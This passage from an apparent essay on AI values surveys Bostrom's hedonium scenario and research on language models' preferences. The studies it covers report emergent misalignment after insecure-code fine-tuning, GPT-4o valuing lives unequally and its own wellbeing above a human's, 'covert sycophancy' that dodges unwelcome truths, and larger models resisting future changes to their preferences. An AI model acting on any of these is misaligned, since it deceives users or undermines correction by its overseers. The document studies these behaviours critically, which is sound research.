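Even if an AI reasoned its way to the true morality, people might not survive. Häggström takes an example from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Suppose hedonistic utilitarianism is true, so the right thing to do is always to produce as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible. A superintelligence that knew this and acted on it would try to turn all the matter it could reach into *hedonium*, whatever arrangement of matter contains the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human bodies are nowhere near that arrangement, so it would convert them too.

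Bostrom suggested a compromise if people could still choose the AI's values. They might keep the Milky Way for themselves and let the AI devote the rest of the accessible universe, a hundred billion other galaxies, to pleasure. But if the Tall Order is true, they can't impose this compromise on a superintelligence that has concluded that it should convert the Milky Way too.

The blogger accepted this implication. He wrote that if it would be objectively good to kill us, we should be killed, and we ought not to worry about an AI that would do it only in that case. Someone could agree that such an AI would be acting rightly and still regard human extinction as a danger that people should know about before they build one. *Against Coercion* makes a similar point about control. If moral realism is true and an AI is a genuine moral agent, it will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers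 want it to. It would then conflict with people wherever their values were mistaken.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the probability that a superintelligence would find and follow the true morality. The chance of disaster is then

*p* × (chance that the true morality is fatal to us) + (1 − *p*) × (chance of disaster otherwise).

The blogger thought that someone who was 99 per cent sure of disaster and found his argument plausible should drop to about 50 per cent. This is right if *p* is 0.5 and an AI following the true morality would certainly spare us, since 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.99 is 0.495. If there is a 20 per cent chance that it would not spare us, the probability of disaster rises to 0.595. Häggström reasons similarly that the Tall Order may lower the risk but can't remove it while we are unsure whether it is true. He put the risk of an existential catastrophe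 from AI over the following hundred years at around 10 per cent.

All this assumes that the AI gets morality right. An AI that could reflect on its values might instead settle on a coherent but false moral system, and be just as confident in it. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* warns that an AI able to ask how it acquired its goals, and whether it endorses them, may be much harder to align and control. Its developers might train it to have decent values and later find that reflection had led it to reject them.

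An AI that ignored people's suffering on Tuesdays might decide on reflection that the exception was arbitrary. But like Petra, it could remove the exception by ceasing to care about suffering at all.

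## What experiments on language models show about coherence and values

Researchers have begun to test language models for some of the qualities philosophers discuss in Petra's case, asking whether more capable models have more consistent preferences and what those preferences are. Evidence of consistency isn't evidence of good values, since Petra is perfectly consistent and still gives no weight to her pain on Tuesdays.

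### Turning choices into a utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 18 open and 5 proprietary models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and the models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked most questions ten times, swapping the order of the options because some models tend to pick whichever comes first.

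They then looked for a utility function that would explain the answers. They assumed that a model's utility for an outcome *x* varies from one answer to the next around an average μ(*x*), with variance σ²(*x*). The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

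Utilities fitted in this way predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also formed cycles like Ruth's less often. Random answers about three outcomes would form a cycle a quarter of the time, but the largest models' answers did so less than 1 per cent of the time. When they answered in their own words, the largest models chose their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

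Models may be less consistent over time. Mazeika and colleagues offered them $1,000 now or another sum after a delay of 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o discounted steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones, and more capable models fitted this pattern more closely. This kind of near bias leads people to change their minds as an event approaches. The researchers didn't repeat the choice as the date drew nearer, so we don't know whether the models would change their minds too.

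None of these utilities has to be a terminal value. The list includes both things people want for their own sake and things they want as means, and Mazeika and colleagues found signs that larger models rate some outcomes by what they lead to. A model may also choose an outcome because a helpful assistant would be expected to choose it.

### Whether GPT-4o values some lives more than others

The study's most alarming results were about trade-offs between lives. The researchers varied the number of lives at stake in each country and fitted a curve of the form *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *N* is the number of lives. In an invented example, the curve is ln *N* for Americans and ln *N* + 2.3 for Japanese people. Ten American lives then have about the same utility as one Japanese life, because ln 10 is about 2.3. GPT-4o's reported trade-off was also roughly ten to one. It also traded about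 ten Christian lives for one atheist's, and rated its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that the forced choice had produced the inequality between countries. They gave GPT-4o a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, and it chose "No preference" for every pair of the 11 countries. When they removed the midpoint, it favoured some countries again. They tested only one model, and they didn't replicate the earlier experiment exactly, because they averaged the ratings instead of calculating exchange rates.

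Mazeika and colleagues had checked that GPT-4o's preferences stayed much the same across seven languages and various wordings and labels, but all those checks used a forced choice. They had also noted that GPT-4o might deny such a preference if asked outright. Its neutral answers could therefore be learned responses to sensitive questions. Or GPT-4o might have no preference between nationalities, and the forced choice might have magnified a faint association. We would learn more from seeing how it allocated scarce medicine when nobody had presented nationality as the issue.

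### Consistency in newer models

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models start on whichever task they picked, which made the choice matter a little more. The models included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, though companies have since released stronger ones. Each model made 900 choices between questions to answer and 720 between pieces of professional work.

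For the questions, cycles again became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67. Some of the weaker models strongly tended to choose whichever option came first, or whichever came second. Without the models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60 for the questions and only −0.25 for the professional tasks. With 13 models left, the −0.25 could easily be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues preferred to include all the models because they considered choosing by position incoherent, whatever its cause. Mazeika and colleagues thought that always answering "A" indicated indifference. This may be right, but a dealer could still exploit such a model by listing his own offer first.

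Utilities can also predict a model's choices without showing what would motivate it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven recent models and predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices not used in the fitting. Wang and colleagues report that Zhou and Ackerman then tried to use these preferences to get better work out of the models and found no reliable effect. If a person said she wanted something but never tried to get it, we would doubt that she valued it much.

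Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) designed a harder test in *Incoherent Values?*. They took 100 outcomes from the 2025 study and arranged seven versions of each in a "ladder", from least to most attractive. They compared every version with the same 30 alternatives. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B, so it should choose each version at least as often as the one below it on the ladder.

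Across 16 model configurations, this held without exception in an average of 59.5 per cent of comparisons. The best score was 80.1 per cent, for Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on. The models picked the better of two versions of the same outcome about 97 per cent of the time, but they didn't apply that ranking consistently when the choice included something else.

The results for the three sizes of GPT-5.4 don't show a steady improvement with size:

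| Model | Consistent ladders, reasoning off | Consistent ladders, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size of GPT-5.4, but another model, GLM-4.5, scored lower with it than without it (70.7 per cent against 79.5).

These low scores are compatible with the earlier finding that cycles are rare. Three outcomes picked at random from a list of 500 usually differ a great deal, while neighbouring steps on a ladder differ only slightly, so small inconsistencies are more likely to appear on a ladder. The test is also strict, because one small dip counts as a failure. But a model passes if its choices don't change at all from the bottom of the ladder to the top. Petra would pass on a ladder of worse and worse Tuesday pains, because she would treat them all alike. Opus 4.6's average curves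 were notably flat, and it had also written most of the ladders, so its high score may overstate its coherence.

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't simply emerge with capability. That seems fair for their test, but it doesn't refute the other results. More capable models seem to form fewer obvious cycles, though they are still far from having one stable ranking they apply everywhere.

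### Whether better models have better values

In the 2025 study, larger models were generally more averse to outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, which is encouraging. They were also less willing to have their preferences reversed in the future, which is good only if those preferences are good.

The utilities of different models grew more alike as the models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues suspected that this happened because companies train large models on much of the same text. Since shared training could explain the agreement, it is weak evidence that intelligent minds discover the same moral truths. Models can also share preferences that have little to do with morality. Wang and colleagues found, for example, that models tend to avoid tasks from real estate.

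All 20 models in that study tended to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues call this "covert sycophancy", because a model can avoid displeasing people by answering a different question. A model that did this more consistently would have more coherent preferences, but it would be less useful to someone who needed to hear bad news. The researchers relied on each model's own labels for the questions, so the models may have avoided those questions because of some other feature. They also had no access to the models before assistant training, so they couldn't tell where the preference came from.

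### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a fairly small set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could also change its answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises the research that followed. The fine-tuned models gave broadly misaligned answers to open questions about power, harm and society, but could still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so they hadn't simply lost their safety training.

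Other researchers produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. It appeared in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families. In some cases they needed to add only a single rank-1 adapter, about the smallest adjustment of this kind to a model's weights.

This has two differing implications for the orthogonality thesis. The models before and after fine-tuning share nearly all their training, yet they express very different values. If they are about equally capable, then capability doesn't determine which values a model expresses, at least at their level of ability. A model that had also lost most of its skills would be poor evidence for this. It would be surprising if such a small adjustment did that much damage, but confirming that it didn't requires testing the model's general abilities before and after fine-tuning.

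People can also change a model's preferences on purpose. Mazeika and colleagues trained the small model Llama-3.1-8B to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent.

On the other hand, training on insecure code changed much more than the model's coding, which we would not expect if values varied independently of everything else a model learns. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several learning schedules and found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well while keeping better values elsewhere. The damage varied from question to question, and the model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted this variation. So what a model has already learned affects how new training changes its values.

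These experiments count against assuming that intelligence and goals are unrelated just because they could vary independently. They don't show that the links between the two favour good values, since a small fault in one area spread to others.

It is also unclear whether the fine-tuned model acquired new aims or learned to write as a careless or malicious person would, since both would produce the same alarming answers to a questionnaire. Either way, the model didn't arrive at its new answers by reasoning.

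### Asking models to think again

The prediction that an advanced AI would give up a bad terminal value depends on what happens when a system reflects. Several studies ask models to reconsider a moral answer, and the results are not very reassuring:

- *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) analyses 129,156 judgments from four models. In 37.9 per cent of the dilemmas, the verdict survived superficial changes but flipped when someone retold the story from another point of view.
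- *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) examines how models respond to the opinions of others. GPT-4o and Phi-4 were far more likely to abandon a moral choice when everyone opposed it than when at least one other party agreed.
- *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compares the values a model states with the advice it gives, both immediately and after a four-step deliberation. As the subtitle indicates, reasoning can fail to bring the two into line.

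In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested whether models change their minds in the right direction. They told nine models that experts or most people favoured a particular answer, without giving any argument for it. On factual questions, the models corrected wrong answers more readily than they abandoned right ones, by an average ratio of 1.58. On moral questions the ratio was 1.04, so they were about as likely to abandon a right answer as to correct a wrong one. Asking them to reason step by step made them more responsive to both helpful and misleading pressure.

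In the moral half of this experiment, the models agreed with the benchmark's answers only 50.3 per cent of the time before any pressure, about the rate expected from random guessing. If their first answers were unrelated to the benchmark's, pressure to change them would count as helpful or misleading more or less at random, and the two rates would be about equal anyway. The result may therefore reflect the test questions more than moral reasoning.

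In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let models revise themselves without telling them which answer was right. Across 54 runs, he gave six models an empty system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation). Each model could write a new prompt, test it in conversations, and then adopt it or declare that it had finished. In some runs Stroganov asked the model to make itself better or happier, and in others he gave it no goal.

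Whether a run stopped depended mostly on the model. The two Claude models declared that they had finished in every run, while GPT-4o did so in only 11 per cent and once went on to a 101st round. Honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing in the prompts of all six models, even after more than 100 revisions. In Häggström's terms, these stated values look like stable points, since the models kept returning to them when they were free to write something else.

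But a model given an empty prompt still has everything its developers trained into it, and developers reward assistants for sounding honest and clear. If a model then writes that it values honesty, it may only be repeating what it was trained to say, without knowing why honesty matters. Stroganov also measured what the prompts said, not how the models behaved, so a model could have praised honesty in every version while still flattering its users.

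A better test of whether reflection improves values would start with a model whose values were bad. Researchers could take a model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code and let it revise itself in the same way, without rewarding it for approved answers. They would also need to check its behaviour as well as its prompt. Even if it reliably moved towards better values, they would still need to rule out that it was returning to the values its developers had taught it before the fine-tuning.
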